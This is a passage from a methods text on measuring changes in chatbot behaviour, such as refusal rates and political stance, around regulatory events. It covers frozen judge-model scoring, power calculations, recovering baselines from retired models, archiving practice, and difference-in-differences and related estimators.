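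Frequent measurement also tempts researchers to test for a change every day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common monitoring practice of rerunning a standard significance test whenever new data arrive. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. Researchers avoid this problem if they fix the date and the test in advance.

### What to measure

No single outcome captures everything a provider might change.

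| Outcome | How to score it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Share of replies that decline all or part of the request | Misses answers that leave out or slant the content |
| Length | Number of words | Moves with a new model's style |
| Accuracy | Share of factual answers that match a fixed key | The key can go out of date, and many political questions have no key |
| Stance | Position for or against a named person or policy | Depends heavily on the scorer's judgement |
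| Reframing | Presence of specific facts, or of substituted official language | Requires a list of expected facts, which someone must choose |
| Embedding distance | Numerical distance between replies | Shows that wording changed but not how |

Refusal is the most common choice, and a series is more useful if it records how each refusal came about. Noels and colleagues separate three kinds. In an *error refusal*, the API returns a moderation error instead of a reply. In a *canned refusal*, many different prompts get the same preset text. In a *generated refusal*, the model declines in its own words. They assume that the first two come from filters and the third from the model's training. If a provider adds a filter after a new rule, canned refusals might therefore rise while generated ones stay flat. Software that automatically retries after an error can hide an error refusal, so it should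 save the error first.

They also count hallucinations, where the model made things up, separately from refusals. Of 156,486 descriptions of political figures, they marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations. If they had counted both as refusals, most of the total would have been hallucinations.

Noels and colleagues detect omissions by checking whether a description leaves out a contribution or crime that most of the other models mention. An event study could use the same method to detect reframing, which matters especially for Chinese models. But the researcher should fix the list of expected facts before the event. If the list is based on the current models each time, a change in those models can alter a system's score even when its own answers stay the same.

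Cen and colleagues needed an outcome that would work for thousands of very different questions, so they turned each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Replies with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings over the whole study and measured how far each day's reply lay from that average:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

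Here u is the embedding of the day's reply and v is the average. The distance is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The results showed gradual drifts as well as abrupt shifts. The shift on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and occurred because OpenAI moved the alias from its May 2024 snapshot to its August one. On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers to exogenous questions but not to endogenous ones, even though it had no access to the news. A change confined to exogenous questions therefore doesn't prove that events in the world caused it.

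Cen and colleagues found no clear cause for the shift on 3 September, which affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini. It is odd for two competing companies to change their models on the same day, especially since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a dated snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed. The researchers' own software may have caused the shift. They switched to a different Perplexity model that day and may have edited something else too, though the paper doesn't say so. An event study would need to rule out this kind of cause before attributing a shift shared by several providers to a regulation.

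An event study should measure embedding distance from the average reply before the milestone, rather than from the average over the whole study. If a model's replies change once, exactly halfway through, the whole-study average lies midway between the old replies and the new ones. Both are then equally far from it, and the chart stays flat. Even with the earlier baseline, embedding distance can't show whether answers became more cautious or merely better written, so it is most useful for finding where researchers should read the replies themselves.

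### Keeping the scorer fixed

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". This fails when a new version declines in different words. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered one question about vote shares with "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards, it more often began "I apologize, but I cannot predict". Both replies decline to give a forecast, but a search for "I cannot" would count only the second, so the chart would show a sudden rise in refusals.

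Many researchers instead use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each reply and scores it. Judges handle new wording better, but providers update them too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models mark the same student essays and compared older judges with newer ones in five cases. Every change of version made the marking harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched judges between years could have seen its pupils' marks fall by that much even if their essays were just as good. Repeating the scoring makes the marks more stable but doesn't remove the bias.

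Adding a correction to the new scores only sometimes works. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave fixed sets of research proposals to old and new versions of three judges. The newer Qwen model was somewhat more lenient, which a correction can largely repair. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and no correction can recover the differences among those proposals. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models and found that a newer judge is not reliably better.

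To keep scoring consistent, researchers should store the full text of every reply and score them all with one frozen scorer after collection ends. They should give the scorer the replies in random order and without dates. A model with downloadable weights is the safest choice, because a provider can withdraw a hosted one. Sunkavalli lost access to one scoring model partway through the study when its provider withdrew it.

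Researchers who need results while the series is still running can't leave all the scoring until the end. Li's solution is to keep a set of old texts that people have already scored and have the judge score them again at regular intervals. Those texts never change, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. In Li's test with a real change of judge version, this check caught the change in all 60 runs.

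Even if the scorer is kept fixed, its accuracy can change as the models it scores change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) distinguishes *future-proofing*, which is how well a judge handles replies from models newer than those it learned from, from *backward-compatibility*, which is how well a newer judge handles older replies. A judge that is weak in either can bias a before-after comparison. Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of prompts in both periods, but its new version refuses more politely. If the scorer catches 95% of the old refusals and 80% of the new ones, the measured rate falls from 19% to 16%, even though the chatbot refuses just as often. Researchers can check for this by labeling a random sample of replies from each period, without knowing which period each reply came from, and comparing the scorer's error rates across the two periods.

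### How small a change the series can detect

The number of prompts and repeats determines how small a change the researcher can distinguish from chance. Take 200 prompts, one reply to each before the milestone and one after, and a refusal rate of 5%. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is:

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

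A real change must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected with the usual 5% significance test (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The smallest detectable change is therefore about 6 percentage points. For an increase it is closer to 8, because the results become noisier as the refusal rate rises above 5%, so a rule that doubled refusals from 5% to 10% could easily go unnoticed.

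Now suppose the researcher collects ten replies to each prompt in each period. If the question is only how the chatbot treats these 200 prompts, the standard error is at most:

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 points

The smallest detectable change is then at most about 2 points. It can be smaller because prompts that the chatbot always refuses or always answers add no noise. For example, if all the refusals come from 20 prompts that the chatbot refuses half the time, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the smallest detectable change falls to about 1.4 points.

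The extra replies needn't cost much. Cen and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to OpenAI for $17,222, including credits, or roughly 0.7 cents each. At that price, 2,000 replies would cost about $14. It is better to collect them over several days than in one afternoon, when a temporary fault could affect every reply.

Repeating prompts helps less if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about political questions in general, because the 200 prompts are only a sample of those questions and a rule may affect some far more than others. If the change in refusal rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the choice of prompts alone adds a standard error of 20/√200, or 1.4 points. The researcher can reduce this error only by adding more prompts.

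All these figures leave out shocks common to a whole release, which can move the refusal rate on every prompt at once. Suppose the shocks from ordinary releases have a standard deviation of 3 points, and one release falls between the two measurements. The standard error of the rule's estimated effect is then at least 3 points, and the smallest detectable effect is more than 8 points. Collecting more replies can't reduce the standard error below 3 points, because they all come from the same two versions of the chatbot.

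## Recovering a baseline when old versions were not archived

An event study needs replies from before the milestone, but often nobody collected any, because people tend to get interested in a rule's effect on a chatbot after they notice the chatbot has changed. An economist can look up last year's share prices, but a chatbot's past answer to a particular question exists only if someone asked it at the time and kept the reply.

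Researchers often can't query an old version, because providers shut down old models. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retirement dates for its API, gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and o1. A newer edition lists shutdowns of the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and of GPT-4.1 and the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the January shutdowns, although its usual minimum for generally available models is six months.

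A model name that still works may now refer to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026 but kept the name. xAI retired Grok 3 that month, and requests for "grok-3" now go to Grok 4.3, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Databricks, which hosts other companies' models, plans to redirect calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026. Redirects keep customers' software running, but a researcher who doesn't check for them can take a "before" measurement from the wrong model.

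### The case for continuous monitoring

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that one-off audits can't cope with systems like these. They want researchers to question the main chatbots every day or week on a wide range of topics and keep the replies. Their article, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sums up the reasons in the acronym DEEP:

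- *Dynamic*: answers vary by chance, and companies change models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it.
- *Ephemeral*: many replies vanish when the user closes the page, and nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question that no one asked.
- *Embedded*: the same model can behave differently in two products because of the software around it.
- *Personalized*: many chatbots remember facts about their users and earlier chats, so two people can get different answers.

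Of the four, ephemerality matters most for event studies because it is the only one that later work can't fix. A researcher can add repeats or test another product next month, but can't go back and ask a question in July 2025.

Metaxa and Engler's article cites results from AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Metaxa helped build and that is described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. In September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion pills, and its refusals returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler accept that this doesn't prove a causal link. The timing is also uncertain because, according to the paper, AI Watchman starts a new round of questions every two weeks and each round takes about ten days. But if the rise was real and lasted only a week, an audit a month later would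 have missed it.

AI Watchman handles the first two problems better than the last two. It queries APIs, has no user history, and only approximates ChatGPT, by combining a model's replies with the results of OpenAI's separate moderation tool. Such an archive is far better than none, but it can't show what a particular user saw in the consumer app.

Metaxa and Engler see cost as the main obstacle. Their preliminary research suggests repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Repeating 200 prompts 20 times each would produce 4,000 replies per round, which would cost about $28 at the 0.7 cents per request that Cen and colleagues paid in 2024. Weekly rounds would cost about $1,500 a year for one model in one language, and about $73,000 for ten models in five languages. A single team can afford the smaller study but probably not the larger one, which supports Metaxa and Engler's call for shared infrastructure.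 They also want legal protection for researchers, since some social media companies have sued outside researchers.

### What can stand in for a missing baseline

If nobody was monitoring the model's outputs, a researcher has to find a substitute baseline. The table ranks five substitutes for a study of a public chatbot, based on a judgement that closeness to what users saw matters more than the freedom to ask new questions.

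| Source | What it preserves | What it loses | Can it answer new questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw replies from an earlier audit | What the system wrote on a known date | Anything the audit didn't ask | No |
| Retained snapshot | The old model on the provider's servers | The old app, with its system prompt and filters | Yes, until the provider retires it |
| Open weights | An exact copy of the old model | The provider's system prompt, filters and search | Yes, for as long as someone keeps a copy |
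| Public conversation logs | Real users' prompts and the replies | A fixed list of prompts, and usually repeats | No |
| Published scores | A number from that date | The replies behind the number | No |

### Replies saved from an earlier audit

Raw replies saved from an earlier audit are the first choice because they reflect whatever filters and instructions the system had that day. The researcher reruns the audit's prompts with the same settings and scores both sets of replies with one frozen scorer. The election series by Cen and colleagues could provide a baseline for late 2024. This approach is limited because someone else chose the prompts, usually for a different purpose.

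*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives an example. The main study tested six systems with scripted users who reveal a political view, ask a political question and then press twice for a direct answer. Timoneda had already run the abortion script on Grok 3 in early February 2026 and saved the conversations, 50 for each of five kinds of user. In July, Timoneda ran the same script on Grok 4.3.

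GPT-5.5 scored every answer from both releases. The stance scale runs from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the averages cover only answers that took a position. Each percentage is out of 150 scored answers, three per conversation.

| User's stated view | Grok 3 took a position | Grok 3's average stance | Grok 4.3 took a position | Grok 4.3's average stance |
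|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 gave strongly liberal users roughly the answers they wanted, but Grok 4.3 did not. Grok 4.3 also answered conservatives much more often than Grok 3 did. Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans more conservative, but the shift isn't uniform, since Grok 4.3 gave moderate conservatives answers closer to the middle than Grok 3 did. Some of the averages are also fragile, such as Grok 3's figure for strong conservatives, which comes from two answers.

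This comparison falls well short of an event study. It covers only two dates, and Timoneda notes that the data can't show why the behaviour changed. Grok 3 was also no longer xAI's newest model in February 2026, so the comparison is between two releases and doesn't track what a typical Grok user saw over those five months.

Researchers also can't add new Grok 3 answers to the saved file. The February script had no version in which the user reveals nothing, so Grok 3's default answer is missing. A researcher who tried to fill that gap in July by requesting "grok-3" would have received answers from Grok 4.3, compared Grok 4.3 with itself and found no change. The researcher could have noticed the redirect on the bill, because xAI charges redirected requests at Grok 4.3's price.

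### Snapshots that providers still offer

Researchers can ask a snapshot that is still running questions that nobody thought of at the time. A snapshot may also remain available after the consumer version is withdrawn. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that these models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and that the API would not change. But OpenAI's retirement list shows that "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, shut down four days later. The remaining snapshots were for developers and may have answered differently from the ChatGPT version.

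A new rule can also change the output of an old snapshot. If a provider responds to the rule by putting a filter in front of all its models, the filter will also apply to any old snapshot queried afterwards. The "before" figure will then include part of the rule's effect, and the study will underestimate that effect. Researchers should therefore compare a snapshot's replies with any that survive from before the event.

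AI Watchman made a check of this kind in the summer of 2025, though its aim was to date an old model. OpenAI's moderation tool gives a text scores and yes-or-no flags for categories such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI still offered an older version under the name "text-moderation-latest", which gives no date. The team resubmitted inputs from earlier research, found that the outputs matched those it had recorded, and labelled the old version's results "July 2024". It could then run its 3,121 Wikipedia articles through the old version and get a data point for a date on which nobody had tested them.

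Matching detailed numerical scores is much stronger evidence that two versions of a moderation tool are the same than matching flags, because different versions would rarely agree to several decimal places. Suppose two different versions give the same flag on 98% of texts. The chance that they agree on all of 100 randomly chosen texts is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so a perfect match on 100 flags would be weak evidence that they are the same version. With 300 texts the chance falls to about 0.2%. The method is harder to use on chatbots, whose wording varies from one try to the next, so a researcher would have to compare refusal rates over many repeats. A match between 2024 and 2025 shows only that the tool behaved the same way at both times, not when OpenAI introduced that version.

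OpenAI lists 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for "text-moderation-latest", so nobody can repeat the check through that route now.

Sometimes another company offers a model for longer than its developer does. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives 15 August 2026 as the retirement date for Grok 4, three months after xAI began redirecting requests for it. Oracle runs some models itself and forwards calls for others to an outside provider, so a researcher should check which applies, because a forwarded call might have gone to Grok 4.3. Customers may also be able to negotiate with OpenAI to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown.

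Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic could therefore reopen an old model one day, perhaps for an auditor, but outsiders can't query the stored weights in the meantime. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. The Decoder reports that the company did not fully shut down Opus 3, partly because the model was popular, but has promised nothing similar for later models.

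### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy can keep querying the model indefinitely. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, gives each version of the files a *revision hash*, a code that identifies it. Researchers can use this hash to download the version that was online before a milestone, provided the developer hasn't deleted it. Because the model runs on the researcher's own computer, no later filter can affect it.

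The provider's earlier filters are missing too, which can matter a great deal for the rules under study. AI Watchman found that DeepSeek's API often refused requests with the error "Content Exists Risk". If these errors come from a filter, a local copy of the weights would never produce them. A researcher who used the local copy as the "before" and the API as the "after" would then mistake the filter for a new response to the rule, even if it predated the rule. The "after" measurement should therefore also come from weights run on the researcher's computer. The study then estimates the effect on the model alone, which is narrower than the effect on what users saw.

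Old models stay available longer if they were popular or if their developers published the weights, so the models that survive are not a random sample. Suppose five chatbots are on the market before a rule takes effect. Two refuse 10% of political prompts and three refuse 30%, for an average of 22%. After the rule, all five refuse 40%, an average rise of 18 percentage points. If providers have since withdrawn the old versions of the two permissive chatbots, a researcher can measure the change only in the other three and will find a rise of 10 points, which is correct for those three but too low for the market. The error could also go the other way, so the researcher should list every system that was available before the event and state which are missing.

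### Conversation logs and published scores

Two large public logs date from the early period of chatbots. WildChat, from Zhao and colleagues (2024), originally contained about a million conversations between volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected from April 2023 to May 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from Zheng and colleagues (2023), has a million conversations with 25 models, from April to August 2023. Metaxa and Engler call efforts to save conversations "isolated and time-limited", which fits both logs. Neither original release covers the US and EU milestones of 2025.

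Comparing refusal rates in a log before and after a date is risky because users choose the prompts. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40% of sensitive prompts and 2% of the rest. If news about a law raises the share of sensitive prompts from 5% to 10%, the overall refusal rate rises from 3.9% to 5.8% with no change in the chatbot. A safer method is to resend relevant prompts from before the event to the current system, along with any earlier turns in the conversation. Most prompts will have only one old reply, so the researcher needs many prompts. The volunteers used a research website connected to the API, so their replies may differ from those in the ChatGPT app.

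Old published scores are the weakest substitute because researchers can't rescore the original replies. Summary scores can also obscure large changes. In Timoneda's data, if refusals count as 5, the middle of the scale, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, and the large change for strongly liberal users almost disappears. Scores also depend on the judge. Timoneda measured how far Grok's answer on gun control moved with each step in the user's politics. The estimate was 0.43 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 0.11 with Claude Opus 4.8, largely because the two judges scored one-word answers differently. Timoneda had the transcripts and could count the one-word answers, but a reader with only one of the two estimates couldn't have found the problem. Old scores can help a researcher decide what to investigate, but they shouldn't be used as the baseline for estimating a change.

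### What to archive before the next milestone

A team that starts in time can avoid all of these substitutes. For each call, it should store:

- the full prompt, including any system prompt and earlier turns
- the complete raw response, including errors, labels and the reason the reply ended
- the model name it requested and the one the provider returned
- every setting, including those left at their defaults
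- the route (app or API), type of account, language and location, and whether search and memory were on
- the times at which it sent the prompt and received the reply, in a single time zone
- the version of the script that made the call.

If an app remembers a tester's earlier political questions, its answers could change for reasons unrelated to any rule. On abortion, Timoneda found that Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Using a new account with memory off is the simplest protection, and scripted users like Timoneda's are a good addition if the budget allows.

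Each reply needs its own time stamp. AI Watchman dates replies by the day their batch finished, and with rounds of about ten days, a reply generated before a milestone could be dated after it. It did record the revision number of every Wikipedia article used as a source text, so later edits couldn't change the prompts.

Changes to the procedure need to be dated too. In AI Watchman's first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals cited the length of the text as the reason. From 15 August 2025, the system shortened the text and tried again after such refusals, which could lower the refusal rate without any change in the model. A later researcher who has the raw replies and a dated log of these changes can apply one rule to the whole series.

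At the end of each day, the team should compute a *cryptographic hash* of the day's file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Posting the code on a public site that records the date lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed since then, and the prompts can stay private. The hash can't show that the replies were genuine, but a second team that independently runs some of the same prompts would help with that.

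A sensible baseline starts at least six months before the milestone, or earlier if a draft rule might prompt companies to act sooner. It needs to include some ordinary model releases so that the researcher can see how much answers change without a new rule. Judging by its snapshot names alone, OpenAI made at least four releases between August 2025 and April 2026, so six months would probably include two or more.

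Starting to collect a baseline six months before the EU's 2 August 2027 deadline for older models would be too late. According to OpenAI's shutdown schedule, the last of its main text models from before August 2025 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a team that starts in February 2027 will probably find none of them in the standard API.

Timoneda's preregistration is a useful model for the written plan. It was posted on Zenodo, a public research archive, on 2 July 2026, before data collection. It set the systems, scripts, scoring instructions, number of conversations and main estimates. Timoneda later changed one model and raised the number of conversations per group from 3 to 50. Both changes are dated and came before the main analysis, so readers can judge them.

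The team should also preregister what it will do if a model is shut down partway through an event study. OpenAI's API can include a shutdown date in its list of models, and a script can check the list every day. Once a date appears, the team should run the old model and its replacement side by side on the full set of prompts until the old one shuts down. The difference between their outputs shows how much of a later jump comes from the switch. OpenAI may give only two weeks' notice for preview models, so the team should prepare the script and the budget in advance.

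## Estimating the change against a comparison

Researchers can estimate the counterfactual in several ways, each of which depends on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A new rule applies to one chatbot provider (the exposed provider) and not to another (the control provider). A research team sends both chatbots the same prompts every week, for 12 weeks before the rule takes effect and 12 weeks after. Sensitive prompts concern subjects the rule covers, and control prompts concern subjects it doesn't. The average refusal rates, all of them invented, are:

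| Provider and prompts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed provider, sensitive prompts | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Exposed provider, control prompts | 3% | 5% | +2 points |
| Control provider, sensitive prompts | 8% | 11% | +3 points |
| Control provider, control prompts | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

### The before-after difference

The simplest estimate subtracts the exposed provider's earlier refusal rate on sensitive prompts from its later one:

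before-after estimate = 20 − 12 = 8 points

The subtraction removes the effect of whatever stayed the same throughout, such as a generally cautious company policy or an unusually provocative set of prompts, but not the effect of anything that changed. To attribute the 8 points to the rule, the team has to assume that refusals would have stayed at 12% without it, which is hard to defend when the company keeps revising the product.

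### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series allows for a trend that was already under way. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, fit the usual equation to features of research abstracts, such as word length, around the release of ChatGPT. It works the same way for weekly refusal rates:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Iₜ + β₃Tₜ + εₜ

Here t is the week number. Iₜ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, while Tₜ is 0 before the event and the number of weeks since the event afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ the trend before the event, β₂ the jump at the event and β₃ the change in trend after it. The error term εₜ is the variation the equation doesn't explain.

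Suppose the exposed provider's refusal rate was already rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. The midpoints of the two periods are 12 weeks apart, so that trend alone would have raised the average by 1.2 points, to 13.2%. The estimated effect would then fall from 8 points to 6.8.

The equation also splits the 6.8-point average between the jump and the change in slope. A jump of 5.7 points plus an extra 0.2 points a week would produce that average, as would a jump of 1.3 points plus an extra 1 point a week. A large jump suggests something the provider switched on in a day, such as a filter, and a steeper slope suggests a gradual rollout.

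The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed refusal rates when the rule took effect. Linden (2026), in *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, warns that a single series can give misleading results if it was already changing direction or outside influences shifted at the same time. A straight line also fits many chatbots poorly, because their refusal rates may barely move between releases and then change in a step. If the "before" period contains one such step, the fitted line will slope as if the change had been gradual, and the projection will continue that slope.

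The timing of a change can undermine a before-after result. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted unspaced em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress and found them 1.55 times as frequent in 2023–2025 as in 2021–2022. The timing of the increase weakens the case that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed how congressional staff write. The time series showed no upward jump at that date, and about 97% of the increase came in 2025, after an election that may also have brought in new staff.

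### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* replaces the projected trend with a comparison series that the rule shouldn't have affected:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The team could use the exposed provider's own control prompts as the comparison, which gives 8 − 2 = 6 points. This removes changes that affected all of that provider's prompts equally, such as the release of a more cautious model. It doesn't remove changes that affected only sensitive subjects, such as a war that made every company wary of political questions.

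The team could instead use the control provider's sensitive prompts as the comparison, which gives 8 − 3 = 5 points. This removes changes common to both providers, such as an industry-wide shift on political questions or a fault in the team's scoring. It does not remove the effects of the exposed provider's other decisions, such as releasing a new model that month.

The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that the average gap between the exposed and control groups would have stayed constant without the event (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). The providers can have different refusal rates. The exposed provider's rate was 4 points higher before the rule, so the team assumes that without the rule it would have reached 15% when the control provider reached 11%.

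The same paper notes that data from before the event often contradict this assumption, and proposes letting the gap follow a line or a curve. If the gap would have grown by 1 point anyway, the rule's effect was 4 points rather than 5. A curve can fit the past more closely than a line, but projecting it forward is riskier, especially with only 12 weeks of data.

Choosing a better control can also help. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted an AI coding tool, matched adopters with similar projects before comparing them. For chatbots, a good control is a provider whose refusals rose and fell with the exposed provider's during earlier releases.

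Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. The exposed provider's refusals rose from 12% to 20% on sensitive prompts and from 3% to 5% on control prompts, which are both increases of two thirds. If a general shift towards caution multiplies refusal rates instead of adding the same number of points to each, it could explain the whole rise on sensitive prompts, and the estimate against control prompts would be zero instead of 6 points. The control provider's refusals rose from 8% to 11%. The same proportional increase would take the exposed provider from 12% to 16.5%, so the estimate against the control provider would fall from 5 points to 3.5.

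The team can check earlier releases to see whether refusals on the two kinds of prompt tended to rise by similar amounts or in similar proportions. It can also include control prompts that the chatbot refuses about as often as the sensitive ones, such as borderline medical questions. If both refusal rates start near 12%, the choice of scale matters much less.

### When the control provider reacts too

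A control provider may respond to a rule that doesn't bind it. It might expect a similar rule at home, plan to enter the regulated market or copy a competitor's policy. In that case, difference-in-differences measures the effect on the exposed provider minus the effect on the control provider.

Suppose the rule caused 2 points of the control provider's 3-point rise in refusals. Without the rule, its refusals would have risen by only 1 point, so the effect on the exposed provider was 8 − 1 = 7 points and the estimate of 5 is too low. If the rule had affected both providers equally, the estimate would have been zero. The estimate could also be too high if the control provider used the rule as a chance to advertise a less restrictive chatbot and its refusals fell as a result.

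A second control provider, with even less reason to respond to the rule, can help show whether the first one responded. If refusals rose by 3 points at the first and 1 point at the second, the first may have reacted to the rule. It may also have changed for an unrelated reason, so the team should check what each company released and announced.

### Event-study regression

An average over 12 weeks hides when the gap opened. An event-study regression estimates it separately for each period, and *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025) describes the standard form:

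Yᵢₜ = ηᵢ + αₜ + Σₖ γₖ · 1{t − Gᵢ = k} + εᵢₜ, for every k except −1

Yᵢₜ is provider i's refusal rate in period t. The term ηᵢ absorbs lasting differences between providers, and αₜ absorbs anything that affected all of them in the same period. Gᵢ is the period when the rule first applied to provider i, so t − Gᵢ is the number of periods from the event. The term in braces equals 1 when that number is k and 0 otherwise, and it's always 0 for a provider the rule never applied to.

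Each γₖ measures how much the gap between exposed and control providers in period k differs from the gap in the last period before the event. Economists call the values for earlier periods *leads* and those from the event onwards *lags*. Suppose the gap in the invented example was 4 points in each of the three months before the rule, then 8, 9 and 10 points. The two leads are 0, and the lags are 4, 5 and 6. The lags average 5 points, the same as the difference-in-differences estimate, but the regression also shows that the effect was still growing.

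A lead far from zero can mean that the trends weren't parallel or that the provider acted early, and *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) considers both possibilities together. Leads near zero are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the trends would have stayed parallel. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that parallel trends are untestable when an event reaches all the exposed units on the same date. The assumption is about what would have happened after that date, so a model release the provider had already scheduled for the same week could violate it without showing up in the leads.

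The baseline month is also worth checking, because every estimate is relative to it. If a temporary fault had widened the gap to 5 points in that month, all three lag estimates would have been 1 point too low. Researchers can make the baseline steadier by averaging over all the earlier months instead, but they must also assume that trends were parallel throughout that period.

Some rules reach providers at different times, as China's security assessments do. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* warns that the standard regression can then be biased if the effect changes over time. The regression partly uses providers that the rule reached early as controls for those it reached later. If the rule is still raising refusals at the early providers, the estimate for the later ones will be too low. Using only providers that the rule hasn't yet reached as controls avoids this.

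### Triple difference

A triple difference uses both the control prompts and the control provider. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) explains that the design suits policies that affect only units meeting two criteria. In the invented example, the rule should affect a reply only if it comes from the exposed provider and concerns a subject the rule covers.

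triple difference = (8 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 4 points

The team gets the same answer by comparing the providers on sensitive prompts (5 points) and subtracting the same comparison on control prompts (2 − 1 = 1 point). *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) calls the comparison on unaffected observations a "placebo" difference-in-differences. The policy can't have caused the placebo result, so that result estimates the bias in the main comparison.

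This removes any general change in the exposed provider's caution and any industry-wide change on sensitive subjects. The remaining assumption is that, without the rule, the gap between sensitive and control prompts would have changed by the same number of points at both providers. This assumption fails if something other than the rule affected only the exposed provider's answers to sensitive prompts, for example if the company retrained its model on political questions after an embarrassing news story.

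The choice between 4 and 5 points depends on why the exposed provider's refusals of control prompts rose by 1 point more than the control provider's. If the rule didn't cause that rise, the team should subtract the 1 point. But the exposed provider may have responded to the rule with a crude filter that also blocks harmless recipes containing a banned word. In that case, the rule raised refusals by 5 points on sensitive prompts and 1 point on control prompts, and the 4 points are the difference between these effects. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) stresses the distinction between an effect and a difference in effects. Reading the newly refused control prompts can help the team judge which explanation is more likely.

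The triple difference doesn't solve the problem of scale either. If shifts in caution multiply refusal rates rather than add to them, the team should compare ratios instead of differences, which shrinks the estimated effect of the rule from 4 points to about 1.7.

Adding a second control provider but no control prompts is a weaker design, though Linden calls it a triple difference too. Suppose refusals of sensitive prompts rose by 3 points at the first control provider and by 1 point at the second. The formula gives (8 − 3) − (1 − 3) = 7, which equals 8 − 1, so the first control provider doesn't affect the estimate. In Linden's worked example, on a California cigarette tax, the estimate compares California with Colorado, and the primary controls, Idaho and Montana, cancel out. Linden acknowledges this but argues that the primary control still helps in judging whether the comparisons share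 a bias.

Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna also show that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another can give a badly biased estimate when researchers need to adjust for differences between the groups. Sending the same prompts to every provider avoids part of this problem. If the sensitive and control prompts still differ in a way that affects their trends, such as language, the team needs one of the estimators their paper develops for such cases.

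### Synthetic control

If a rule exposes one provider and no single control resembles it, researchers can build a comparison from several. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of the control providers, with weights chosen so that it tracks the exposed provider before the event:

counterfactual at time t = Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ

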